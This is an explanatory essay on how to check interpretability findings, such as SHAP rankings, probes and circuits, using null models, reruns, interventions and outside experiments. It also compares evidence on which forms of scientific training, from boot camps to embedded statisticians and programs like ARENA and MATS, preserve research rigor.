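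Comparing SAEs with SHAP tests the pattern in the table of past cases. Neither method has compulsory checks, but SAE papers are more likely than SHAP papers to have reviewers who know the method. If SAE papers turn out to be no better than SHAP papers, reviewers' knowledge probably matters less than the table suggests.

The forecast about other datasets already has some support. The preprint of *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, which used data up to 2024, flagged five datasets, and the published version flagged nine a year later. The two versions searched different databases, so the change in method may explain part of the increase. New data releases could also push a dataset above its trend, so someone should read a sample of the papers before attributing the excess to mass production.

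If null models become common by 2028, the reason will matter for later forecasts. If their use rises sharply at journals that require them but changes little elsewhere, that would suggest the requirement caused the increase. If it rises by a similar amount at journals without a requirement, that would suggest that making checks easy can change practice by itself, which did not happen with Mendelian randomization.

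## How to check an interpretability finding before relying on it

Few published interpretability findings come with a null model or a test of stability, so anyone who wants to build on one may have to check it themselves. The procedure below has seven steps and starts with the one that takes the least work. A finding that fails an early step usually isn't worth testing further.

| Step | Choice to make | Sign of failure |
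|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Does it concern the model or the world, and which quantity supports it? | The quantity measures something else |
| 2. Check the model's predictions | Which test data and which simple baseline? | Leakage, or no gain over the baseline |
| 3. Run null models | What to randomize, and how many times? | The null models score about as well |
| 4. Repeat the analysis | Which seeds, data and settings to vary? | The finding comes and goes |
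| 5. Look for rival explanations | Which kinds of explanation to allow? | A conflicting explanation fits equally well |
| 6. Intervene on the model | Which parts to change, and to what? | The output doesn't change as predicted |
| 7. Test the claim in the world | Which experiment or new data? | The prediction fails |

The central steps come mainly from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux and colleagues, who distinguish four ways for a finding to go wrong:

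- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the particular data, random seed or settings, or on a search that nobody corrected for multiple comparisons.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the model badly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch:** the estimand, the quantity the researcher measures, isn't the one the claim is about.

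More data of the same kind can reduce estimation error, but it can't choose between explanations that make the same predictions about those data.

### State the claim

Suppose a team trains a model to predict from a bacterium's genes whether it resists an antibiotic, and SHAP ranks one gene first. The team could be making any of three claims:

| Claim | Concerns | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
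| The model relies on the gene | The model | The prediction changes when someone changes the gene in the input |
| The gene predicts resistance | The world | The association holds in bacterial families that weren't in the data |
| The gene makes bacteria resistant | The world | The antibiotic works better after someone deletes the gene |

The SHAP ranking gives some support to the claim about the model and much less to the others. Likewise, an accurate probe is evidence only of what a layer contains, not of what the network uses.

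The team should also say which bacteria the claim covers. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, asks researchers to name the population and explain why their data represent it.

Finally, the team should list the kinds of explanation it considered. If it tested only three possible mechanisms, it has shown only that the one it chose is the best of those three. Méloux and colleagues concede that their approach doesn't stop a researcher from framing the question so that a favorite explanation wins. They ask researchers to report the framing so that readers can treat it as an assumption.

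### Check the model's predictions

People can learn little about the world from a model that predicts poorly, even if the explanation of it is faithful. An auditor may still want to explain such a model because a hospital is using it. The minimum check is to compare the model's score on data not used to build it with the score of a simple method such as logistic regression.

Many studies don't meet this minimum. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues cite a review of 100 neuropsychiatry studies that claimed to predict patients' outcomes. Of these, 45 reported only how well the model fit the data used to build it. They also describe a commercial model that hospitals across the United States used to predict sepsis. One of its inputs was whether the patient had an antibiotic prescription, which doctors typically write after diagnosing sepsis.

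Surprisingly good accuracy is a warning sign. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a paper that claimed to predict hit songs with 97% accuracy, although earlier studies had found hits hard to predict. The results were bogus. A completed checklist doesn't necessarily rule out such problems, because existing reporting standards often don't address leakage, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out.

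### Run null models

To compare a finding with null models, the researcher repeats the whole analysis on $B$ null networks, for example copies with randomized weights, and calculates a Monte Carlo p-value:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of null networks that score at least as well as the real one}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 100 null networks match or beat the real one, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real network as a member of the group and keeps the false-positive rate at or below its nominal level for any number of null networks, $B$.

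A small $B$ limits how low the p-value can go. With $B = 20$ null networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which barely passes the usual 5% threshold. If one null network does as well as the real one, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 0.095.

If a researcher tests all 12 layers of a network, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.05/12, or 1/240, which requires at least 239 null networks. Twenty are enough to reach significance if the researcher instead records the best score from any layer of each null network and compares every real layer with those scores. The permutation test in brain imaging uses the same method when it records the largest cluster from each shuffle.

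*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments with this test, each using 100 null networks.

In the sentiment experiment, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative using BERT's activations on 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but their accuracy was not distinguishable at any layer from that of probes on the randomized networks.

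The next experiment used 500 sentences to test whether probes could identify each word's part of speech. Only BERT's middle layers beat the randomized networks. With 100 randomized networks, the p-value can't go below 0.0099, so no layer could have passed a Bonferroni correction for 12 layers. Since some layers did pass, the threshold must have been looser, and having too few randomized networks can't by itself explain why every sentiment layer failed.

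The geography probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small language model called Pythia-160M. The null networks kept the trained embeddings (the numbers that represent each word fragment before the first layer) and randomized everything after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, which fell to about 38% after the randomized layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the randomized ones, and by the final layers the gap was about 25 standard deviations. A small difference can still be far too large to be due to chance, so researchers should report its size as well as its p-value.

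### What it means to lose to a null model

The trained and randomized versions of BERT both carry information about sentiment. A review that contains the word "awful" is probably negative, and a probe can detect individual words even in a randomized network, as sparse autoencoders can. The sentiment result therefore doesn't show that BERT's activations lack information about sentiment, because the test measures only whether training added more that the probe could read.

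The test may also have missed a real difference. BERT's later layers showed a clear upward trend relative to the randomized networks, although none reached significance. These probes give no good evidence that BERT learned to represent sentiment, but someone who only wants to sort reviews can still use them.

The choice of null model depends on the question:

- Randomizing all the weights tests whether training added anything.
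- Randomizing the layers but keeping the embeddings tests whether the layers added anything to what the embeddings already contained.
- Shuffling the labels tests whether the activations are related to the labels at all. A randomized BERT would pass this test, so it can't detect a dead salmon.
- Rotating the activations, which mixes the neurons together but preserves distances, tests claims about individual neurons. It is useless for an ordinary linear probe, which can undo the rotation.

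The team studying antibiotics could check a SHAP ranking by shuffling the resistance labels among the bacteria, retraining the model and seeing how large the top score gets by chance. It could also check a sparse autoencoder against the random baselines that some protein researchers have tried.

Most of these tests take little compute. Probing a randomized network doesn't require retraining the network itself, and researchers can often reuse activations they have already saved. Shuffling labels for SHAP requires retraining, but most models trained on medical or genetic tables are small.

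### Repeat the analysis

A finding can beat every null model and still depend on an arbitrary choice, as circuit discovery shows. To score a connection in a language model, researchers run the model on a sentence, then run it again with that connection's value replaced by its value on an altered sentence. The connection's score is the change in the output, averaged over many sentences. Researchers keep the connections with the highest scores.

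Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the resulting circuits vary. They used GPT-2 and two versions of a Llama model, on tasks such as choosing a verb form that agrees with a noun. They created 100 new datasets by sampling from the original one with replacement, and reran the whole analysis on each. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index:

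$$J = \frac{\text{connections in both circuits}}{\text{connections in either circuit}}$$

Two circuits of 20 connections each that share 10 of them have an index of 10/30, or 0.33, so circuits can have half their connections in common and still get a low value.

They also paraphrased the prompts, altered the sentences to varying degrees, and changed how they averaged the scores. The circuits were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes. The fast approximation researchers usually use to estimate importance added to the instability, but exact scores for GPT-2 also varied widely between sentences. Some of this variation may be real, since a connection can matter for one sentence and not for another. If so, an average circuit may poorly describe what happens in most sentences.

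What to vary in a check depends on the claim. A company that wants to explain a particular model shouldn't retrain it, because that would produce a different model. The team studying antibiotics should retrain its model, because correlated genes can swap ranks between training runs.

No one has established how much agreement is enough. The team could report how often its main finding recurs, for example that the gene ranked in the top ten in 90 of 100 reruns, which is more informative than an average overlap. Stability is still weak evidence that the finding is true, because a flaw in the data will affect every rerun. The interviewers' skipping rule affected both surveys of depression symptoms in this way.

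### Look for rival explanations

Before comparing explanations, a researcher should check whether the favored one fits the model's behavior. If the best circuit of a given size reproduces only half of the model's answers, the model may not be using a circuit of that size.

Two different explanations may both be right, for example because one describes individual neurons and the other describes whole layers. In their study of small XOR networks, Méloux and colleagues counted explanations as incompatible only if they addressed the same behavior, simplified it in the same way, and disagreed about the algorithm or its location.

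*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of a real conflict. A model has an input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, that each copy it. The output is 1 if either part is 1, so it always equals $X$. To test a circuit, a researcher sets everything outside it to 0 and checks whether the output is still right.

The circuit with only $A$ passes perfectly, and so does the circuit with only $B$. The two are incompatible, because each implies that the part it leaves out plays no role. The circuit with both parts also passes. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because $A$ and $B$ are the same size and play identical roles. Neither does testing more inputs, since 0 and 1 are the only ones.

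An honest researcher would now report that either part is sufficient and that the evidence can't identify a single circuit. Publishing only the circuit with $A$ would be an arbitrary choice, even though that circuit is perfectly accurate.

### Intervene on the model

Forcing one part to take a value it wouldn't normally have breaks the tie:

| Test | Full model | Circuit with $A$ | Circuit with $B$ | Circuit with both |
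|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X = 0$, $A$ forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| $X = 0$, $B$ forced to 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |

The bold entries are wrong predictions. Only the circuit with both parts gets every row right.

The kind of intervention matters. Setting $A$ to 0 in the full model doesn't change the output, because $B$ still supplies the answer, and removing only $B$ doesn't change it either. A researcher who removed parts one at a time could conclude that neither matters, although removing both leaves the output stuck at 0. Large language models also have backup pathways of this kind, a phenomenon researchers call the "hydra effect".

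In the example, we know where the two pathways are and how to separate them. In a large network, a backup pathway may operate only on certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose it. Interventions can also support more than one explanation. In one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms by copying values from one run of the network into another. Both algorithms predicted the effects perfectly, and each matched more than one part of the network.

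An intervention needs its own control. If changing a "zinc-binding" feature disrupts a protein model's predictions, the researcher should also change unrelated features by the same amount. If those changes disrupt the same predictions just as much, the label doesn't explain the disruption.

### A positive control on a microchip

An intervention can be perfectly accurate and still mislead the person who interprets it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand completely. It ran early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. They simulated its 3,510 main transistors while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

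First they disabled each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. A further 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

Some of those 186 transistors carry out basic operations, such as parts of addition, that Donkey Kong happens to need in order to start. Calling them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be wrong, and testing more games would probably have shown that they aren't specific to that game.

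Their other methods had mixed results. A few transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the five they examined had no direct role in setting brightness. Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another, correctly showed that the chip's registers influence its accumulator, where the chip stores results. But in Pitfall, the method missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

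They also summarized the activity of all the transistors as six patterns, some of which closely matched the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing. This was a success, although they chose six because that number gave the most interpretable patterns, and they then compared the patterns with 25 known signals. A neuroscientist studying an unfamiliar brain could not tell these correct results from the incorrect ones.

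Jonas and Kording set a high standard for success, without a numerical pass mark. They wanted the kind of account that an engineering student could give. A chip also differs from a brain in many ways, and starting up three games uses only some of the chip's functions. They reply that the chip should be the easier case, since it is smaller, has one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time.

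Users of interpretability methods can run similar controls on a much smaller scale. The team studying antibiotics could simulate resistance caused by a few chosen genes and check whether SHAP ranks them highly, as Chen and colleagues did with 40 genes in leukemia patients. If SHAP misses those genes, the team has little reason to trust it to find unknown ones.

### Test the claim in the world

Except for the test of the model's predictions, the checks so far concern only the model. To show that the gene causes resistance, the team has to delete it from resistant bacteria and see whether the antibiotic now works. The team should decide beforehand what result would count against the claim.

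Researchers should also delete some genes that the model ranked low. If these deletions weaken resistance as often as deleting high-ranked genes does, the ranking was no better than picking genes at random.

A failed experiment isn't always decisive, because bacteria can have backup pathways too. If a second gene does the same job, deleting the first will change nothing, as removing $A$ changed nothing in the example. Adding the first gene to bacteria that lack both may reveal its effect, as forcing $A$ to 1 did when $X$ was 0.

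Earth scientists and doctors often can't run the experiment they need. They can test the model's predictions on data from another region or hospital, but this supports only a claim about association. A barometer, for example, predicts storms in new places but doesn't cause them. For a causal claim, they need a natural experiment or a carefully designed observational study, each of which requires its own assumptions.

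### What reviewers should require

REFORMS gives reviewers a good starting point for the model itself. Nineteen researchers from computer science, mathematics, and the social and biomedical sciences agreed on its 32 items. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, in *REFORMS checklist template*, ask authors to say where the paper reports each item or why it doesn't. The most useful items for a reader of interpretability studies concern:

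- the population that the claim covers
- fair comparisons with simpler models
- three sources of leakage: test data that influence training, related or duplicate cases in both sets, and inputs that give away the outcome
- uncertainty in the model's performance
- evidence from other settings, and settings where the authors don't expect the findings to hold

But no item asks whether an explanation of the model is correct. A paper could satisfy all 32 and still present a SHAP ranking as a list of causes. Reviewers should therefore also ask for:

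1. One sentence that states the claim and whether it concerns the model or the world
2. The score of a suitable null model next to the real score, with the number of null runs
3. The share of reruns in which the main finding recurred
4. Any conflicting explanation that fit about as well
5. For a claim about the world, evidence that doesn't come from the model

Sarpong and Commey's proposed attribution checklist covers some of these checks for SHAP and similar methods. A reviewer with little time should insist on the null model for claims about the model and on outside evidence for claims about the world.

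Reviewers should see the code and data before they accept the paper. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share data on request. For 1,669 of those papers (93%), the authors didn't share it. Requests from conference organizers can help. In 2018, about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, included code and data. The share rose above 75% after the conference introduced a checklist the next year, even though sharing remained optional. That is a larger improvement than followed the ARRIVE checklist, perhaps because authors can still share code after they finish a study. The before-and-after comparison at NeurIPS wasn't randomized, so other changes may have contributed.

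Checking shared code can be a lot of work. The editors of one special issue on predicting children's lives spent 13 months trying to reproduce its 12 papers, and succeeded with seven. AI agents should now make such checks much less work.

### Exploring and confirming

Researchers don't need all seven steps when they are only looking for ideas. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues expect their checklist to be less useful where verification is easy, as when a laboratory can directly measure a new drug's properties.

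Researchers should not present an idea from exploration as a result before testing it. They can set some data aside before they begin, explore the rest freely, and use the reserved data once to test what they find. Crystallographers similarly keep some reflections out of refinement. In an exploratory paper, researchers should also report how many features they examined.

A paper presented as exploratory still needs confirmatory evidence if its title or abstract says that a gene "drives" a disease, because that is a confirmatory claim.

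### Other views on what interpretability needs

Some researchers think the failures come from immature methods, and that better ones will make most of this checking unnecessary. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the improvements so far have been statistical remedies under other names, such as limiting a probe's complexity or comparing it with a random baseline. That's a fair reply, but future methods could still need less checking. People who use current tools still have to check their results, and they can show that a new method is better only by testing it in similar ways.

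Realists about mechanisms object to treating explanations as mere summaries. They think a network actually implements a particular algorithm, which researchers should try to find. This gives them even more reason to look for rival explanations, since they can't tell which algorithm the network uses from evidence that fits two equally well. Some realists would choose the simpler algorithm, which is often sensible but doesn't help when two circuits are equally simple, like those with $A$ and $B$.

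Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps with a task, and don't much mind if another explanation would have helped as much. This suits many adopting fields. A biologist looking for promising experiments doesn't need to find the only correct circuit inside a protein model. But a claim of usefulness also needs a baseline, such as how often hypotheses from a simpler method succeed.

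## Which kinds of training have preserved rigor

Researchers will run a null model only if they know that they need one and can tell which kind suits their question. They might learn this in any of four ways:

| Model | What it teaches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short courses and boot camps | An overview of methods, with exercises | Days or weeks of each student's time |
| Courses by a software's makers | How to use one package, and the theory behind it | Up to a week for students, plus the developers' time |
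| Apprenticeships and joint degrees | Judgment, from working beside experienced people | Years of a student's time and much of a mentor's |
| Methodologists in research teams | Little formally, since the expert shares the work | An expert's salary for as long as the research lasts |

It is hard to tell whether any of these kinds of training leads to better research, because programs mostly ask participants how much they liked the training. *Modular, focused data science education improves biomedical learners' abilities* (2025) reports that data science courses have multiplied rapidly, but that there are no robust studies of whether they work.

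### What laser builders couldn't learn from papers

In 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports. The laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning people who had a working laser, or by taking on someone who had built one.

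In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins says one reason for the failures is that a circuit diagram doesn't show how long the wires should be. People who worked from a diagram naturally left a large, heavy capacitor on the bench, so the wire from it to the top electrode was too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

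This is an example of tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) defines it as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but can't, or don't, put into formulas, diagrams or instructions. Sometimes an expert keeps a trick secret. In other cases the expert doesn't realize that a step matters, or that a newcomer would do it differently. Some tacit knowledge stops being necessary once people understand the procedure better or a machine automates it.

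People who use interpretability methods presumably have tacit knowledge too, such as a feel for when a probe is only detecting individual words. Laser builders find out that they lack such knowledge when the laser doesn't work, but SHAP returns a ranking however little its user knows, so a user may not notice that anything is missing.

Personal contact also creates trust, which can be a problem. Around 1980, physicists in Moscow reported that a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating for an extraordinarily long time. No Western laboratory matched their measurements until 1999, when a Moscow physicist helped a team in Glasgow do it. The Glasgow team had become convinced a year earlier, after spending a few days in Moscow and seeing how carefully the Russians worked, even though they hadn't seen a successful measurement.

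Their trust was justified and also fairly safe. Collins explains that mistakes in this experiment usually make the vibration die away too soon, so careless work was unlikely to produce the Russian result. But careless interpretability work often produces a finding, so an apprentice who trusts a mentor can pick up bad habits as easily as good ones.

### Do boot camps work?

The best-known study of short training, *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students* (Feldon, Jeong and colleagues, 2017), followed 294 doctoral students in the life sciences at 53 American institutions. Of these, 48 had attended a boot camp of up to two weeks or a summer program of four to eight weeks, just before or just after their first year.

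The students submitted research proposals or reports they had written alone, before they started and after each of their first two years. Two experts scored each one for skills such as experimental design and data analysis, without knowing who had written it. Feldon's team also tracked the students' publications, confidence and sense of belonging to the research community.

The study made 115 comparisons between students who had attended and students who hadn't, then repeated them with a second set of adjustments for the students' backgrounds. Two differences were significant at the 5% level in the first round and four in the second, when chance would produce about six in each. All favored the students who had not attended, and none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

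The study was observational, so the students who attended may have differed from the others in ways that hid a benefit. It was also small, with 48 students in one group and 246 in the other, so even an observed difference of zero is compatible with a true benefit of about 0.3 standard deviations. Feldon and colleagues had predicted no significant differences, and a small study makes that prediction easy to confirm. Still, they found no sign of a benefit even for the skills the boot camps taught most often, such as data analysis and programming.

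The Carpentries, which teaches programming and data skills in two-day workshops, replied to the study in *When Do Workshops Work?* (Word, 2017). Word objects that the study pooled programs with different aims. A writing camp might improve writing, but the measured effect would shrink when averaged over students who had attended a statistics camp instead. Word also points out that doctoral students later take longer courses, which may teach everyone the same things.

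The point about later courses matters most for interpretability. A doctor who attends a workshop on SHAP may never take another course on it, and Feldon's results provide little evidence about workshops with no later teaching.

The Carpentries' own evidence is weaker than Feldon's. In a survey of 530 workshop attendees, 77% said they were more confident with the tools and 54% said they had made their analyses more reproducible. Word reasonably argues that people can judge their own confidence and work habits, but confidence is a poor goal for a method that people often misread. A workshop that made doctors more confident with SHAP without making them more careful would do harm.

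Both sides agree that students learn more when teachers spread the same material over a longer time. Feldon and colleagues cite a comparison of two versions of a first-year college statistics course, in which students who took it over six months did better on tests than those who took it over eight weeks. They suggest that short courses remain popular because students tend to mistake intensity for effectiveness and faculty like having less teaching to do.

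Boot camps may work better for practical skills in the short term. *The Otolaryngology boot camp*, a review of courses for trainee ear, nose and throat surgeons, concludes that they help for up to about six months but that any lasting effect is uncertain.

### Courses taught by the software's makers

The developers of SPM, FSL and AFNI teach courses on brain imaging that typically last from a few days to a week and combine lectures on the statistics with practice in the software. Neurohackademy, a two-week summer school at the University of Washington, is less tied to one package. It teaches programming, data sharing and reproducible analysis, and participants work on projects together.

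Courses taught by a package's makers ought to help, because the makers know its assumptions best. But the surveys of fMRI thresholds sorted papers by software, not by whether the researchers had taken a course, so they can't show whether the courses helped. Many of the FSL users who kept its loose default may never have attended one.

Makers don't always know which steps matter, either. One laboratory that had built a TEA laser gave others the equations for the shape of its electrodes, along with the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Collins reports that one laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. But another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked.

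The fMRI developers were in a similar position with cluster correction. They could teach the theory well, but nobody had yet measured the correction's error rate on a large collection of real scans. A course can only warn users about problems its teachers know of, which is a reason to also teach users to run their own negative controls.

### Apprenticeships and joint degrees

Long training gives students time to absorb the tacit knowledge that a short course has to leave out. However, studies of long training tend to measure publication and citation counts rather than rigor.

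*Productivity, impact, and collaboration differences between transdisciplinary and traditionally trained doctoral students* compares ordinary doctoral students with a small group whose training spanned several disciplines. The two groups published equally often, but the second group's papers had more impact and involved more collaboration across disciplines. That doesn't show that the papers were sounder, since the mistaken vitamin D papers in epidemiology also had plenty of impact.

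*How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program* compares undergraduates in one-year and two-year versions of a research program. The two-year students had higher ratings for research skills and more publications, but they also had twice as long to do research. They did not get better grades or go on to graduate school at a higher rate.

Epidemiology relies heavily on long training, usually a series of courses in study design and statistics. Many universities have a biostatistics department whose members teach these courses and also work on medical studies. There is much better evidence that their work on studies preserves rigor than that their teaching does.

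### Statisticians on the research team

In 2002 Douglas Altman and colleagues published a survey of authors who had submitted papers to two leading medical journals. They found that editors were more likely to reject a paper without review if nobody with training in research methods had helped with it. Newer studies have looked at the papers themselves.

*The incremental value of the contribution of a biostatistician* (Held, Steigmiller and colleagues, 2022) compared 95 papers that had a University of Zurich biostatistician as a co-author with 95 papers from the same university and its hospitals that did not. Raters who couldn't see the authors' names scored each paper from 0 to 11 on matters such as missing data and the choice of sample size. Papers with a biostatistician scored 1.60 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 2.28).

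Careful researchers may be more likely to ask a statistician for help, which would explain some of the difference. The biostatisticians were also evaluating their own group's papers and chose the scoring items, although people from outside their departments did the scoring.

A good score for reporting doesn't guarantee a correct analysis. *A systematic review of cluster randomised trials in residential facilities* (Diaz-Ordaz, Froud and colleagues, 2013) came closer to measuring correctness. It examined 73 trials that randomly assigned whole care homes, or parts of them, to a treatment. Residents of one home share staff and routines, so their outcomes tend to be alike. An analysis that treats those outcomes as independent will produce too many false positives.

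Of the 51 trials with a statistician or similar expert among the authors, 41 (80%) allowed for this in their analysis, compared with 13 of the 22 others (59%). After adjustment for the date and the journal's policy, the odds were 3.1 times as high with an expert, though the confidence interval was wide (1.1 to 8.7). Trials with an expert were also more likely to plan their sample size correctly, but after the same adjustment that difference could be due to chance.

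The journals' support for CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines for trials, made no clear difference to how often trials used a suitable analysis. Among trials published from 2005 on, 73% of those in journals with weak support used one, compared with 83% in journals with moderate support and 80% in journals with strong support.

Other studies have mostly also found that experts help. *Scoping review on interventions to improve adherence to reporting guidelines* lists three studies that found significantly better reporting in trials involving a statistician, and one that found no such link.

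None of these studies randomly assigned statisticians to teams, but one experiment randomly assigned statistical reviewers to manuscripts. In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) divided 129 manuscripts at a Spanish medical journal into four groups. One group got an extra reviewer with statistical expertise, one went to reviewers who had received a suggestion to use a reporting checklist, one got both and one got neither.

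Two evaluators then scored each paper before and after peer review on a scale from 36 to 180, without knowing which group it was in. Papers with a statistical reviewer improved by about 10 points, and the others by fewer than 5. The difference was 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7), or roughly 0.3 standard deviations of the original scores. Suggesting a checklist added only 0.9 points, which could be due to chance.

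A statistician who joins a team at the start can fix a bad design that a reviewer would see too late, after the data are in. One might therefore expect a larger benefit from involving the statistician early, though this trial didn't test it. A biology laboratory could similarly bring in an interpretability researcher before it trains its model. That person could set data aside, choose the null models and object to a claim while the biologists can still change it.

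### Better training or more money?

Disciplines that can afford biostatistics departments can usually also afford large samples and good data, so comparing disciplines can't show how much the training itself contributed. In genetics, for example, these advantages are hard to separate because consortia brought in expertise and hundreds of thousands of participants at the same time.

Comparisons within one setting are more useful than comparisons across settings. Held's team compared papers from the same university, which removes some differences in funding, but not those between clinics. Cobo's team assigned reviewers at random, so differences in authors' funding can't explain the result. Together, these studies make it likely that expertise matters in its own right, at least for how well researchers report their work.

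Good training in a discipline didn't prevent all serious errors. Well-trained epidemiologists made the vitamin D error, for example. But people could mass-produce Mendelian randomization papers without any training in epidemiology, and many of the later candidate-gene studies came from outside genetics.

Anyone predicting how a method will fare should therefore consider what share of its users have had the training, as well as how good the training is. Easy-to-use software tends to lower that share. Experts are too scarce to join every team, and as Word says, a short workshop may then be the only alternative to people teaching themselves.

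### How people learn interpretability now

Most of the larger training programs prepare people for careers in AI safety. ARENA, a five-week program in London, received 571 applications for its course in May and June 2026, and 26 people completed it. Twelve of them had a doctorate or were working on one, and their backgrounds included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics.

Participants spent one week on interpretability, covering topics such as probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits. The published list of topics doesn't include negative controls or randomized networks, although the exercises may cover them. Some participants said they got through only about half of that week's material. In another week, on testing language models, some asked for more guidance on baselines and statistical significance.

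ARENA measures learning by asking participants to rate themselves. Their average rating for interpretability rose from 3.7 to about 6.3 out of 10, and for finding circuits from 4.3 to 7.9. These self-ratings don't measure whether participants can recognize a spurious circuit.

MATS is closer to an apprenticeship. Fellows spend 12 weeks on research with a mentor, and for summer 2026 MATS offered each of them a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 worth of computing, and housing. It places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors at a time, so mentors' attention is probably harder to provide than the money.

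MATS tracks its alumni's jobs, papers and citations. According to an analysis of a survey that 123 alumni answered, successful alumni were more likely to respond, and alumni's opinions of the program's influence are not a controlled estimate of it. The nearest thing to a measure of quality is the median score of 76 out of 100 that alumni gave fellows' research plans in the winter of 2023–24. MATS would need grades for similar people who hadn't taken part to show what the program added.

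Both programs take people away from their jobs for weeks. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time course, which fits the evidence on spacing better than a boot camp does. Like the other two programs, the course is for people who want to work on AI safety.

Scientists who want to use interpretability in their own discipline have fewer training options. At a 2025 workshop for astronomers, *Interpretability tools in scientific Machine Learning* (Acquaviva, 2025) had a single 90-minute session. That is enough time to explain what the tools are for, but hardly enough to practice checking their results.

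In a much more ambitious course at Northeastern University in spring 2026, the Bau Lab (2026) formed teams of a doctoral student from another discipline, one or more computer science students and a mentor from the lab. Each team studied how language models represent concepts from the doctoral student's discipline. Bau Lab's *Week 0* lists validation among the methods and sets aside time near the end for skepticism. The course combines long training with an embedded expert, and it looks the most likely of the current programs to pass on good habits. However, the teams aimed to publish at machine-learning conferences, where reviewers may not know enough about the other discipline to question claims about it.

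A learning objective of *AI Interpretability*, a course that draws on statistics, causal inference and philosophy, is for students to judge claims about mechanisms by causal evidence and robustness. That is the right skill to teach, but listing it as an objective doesn't show that students learn it.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) mainly provides tools. It gives researchers and students free remote access to large models they couldn't run themselves. It is also building a community of users with a network of 63 universities and colleges. *NDIF*, a poster for neuroscientists, presents a teaching platform and software for recording and changing a model's activations.

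NDIF could make interventions and controls practical for people without powerful computers. It could also let people run an analysis before they know how to check it, as MR-Base did for Mendelian randomization. Its developers could reduce that risk by having the software offer a comparison with unrelated features or a randomized network by default.

### A blind test for trainees

A training program could test whether it teaches rigor by giving trainees a problem with a known answer. Each trainee would receive a network's activations, along with labels such as parts of speech, and decide whether the network had learned to represent those labels through training. The program would toss a coin to choose between a trained network and a copy with randomized weights.

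The trainees shouldn't see the network's output, because gibberish would reveal that the language model is randomized. They should be able to generate more randomized copies, but the instructions shouldn't suggest it, since the exercise partly tests whether they think of it. They should also be allowed to use the AI tools they would use at work.

Each trainee would write a short report and give a probability that the network had learned the property. Graders who don't know which network each report describes would count false claims about randomized networks and missed findings in trained ones. They would count both because a trainee could avoid every false claim by doubting everything.

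Trainees can be asked for the probability that a network has not been randomized. Their penalty can then be the squared difference between that probability and the truth (0 if the network is randomized, 1 if it is not), which rewards them for judging their own uncertainty accurately. For a randomized network, a trainee who says 90% gets a penalty of 0.9² = 0.81, and one who has no idea and says 50% gets 0.25.

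Sentiment in BERT would be a bad property to choose, because a trainee who concluded that the network's training had no effect on it would be right. Parts of speech or geography would work better, in the layers where trained networks outperform randomized ones.

Suppose 60% of untrained people make a false claim about a randomized network, and a course reduces that to 30%. A study would need about 42 people in each group, all analyzing a randomized network, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the course only reduced the share to 45%, the study would need about 173 people per group. ARENA's 26 participants are too few in either case, so several programs would have to share one test.

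Programs with many more applicants than places could also choose by lottery among those they consider equally qualified. The people who lose the lottery would make a fair comparison group, which Feldon's study lacked. Both groups would take the test at the end of the course and again a year later, because the benefits of a short course may fade.

The test covers only claims about a model. A second exercise could use simulated patient data in which a feature such as breakfast improves the model's predictions but is unrelated to the disease, and ask trainees what they would tell a doctor about the SHAP ranking. After two or three years, graders could check whether the trainees' published papers include null models and separate claims about the model from claims about the world.
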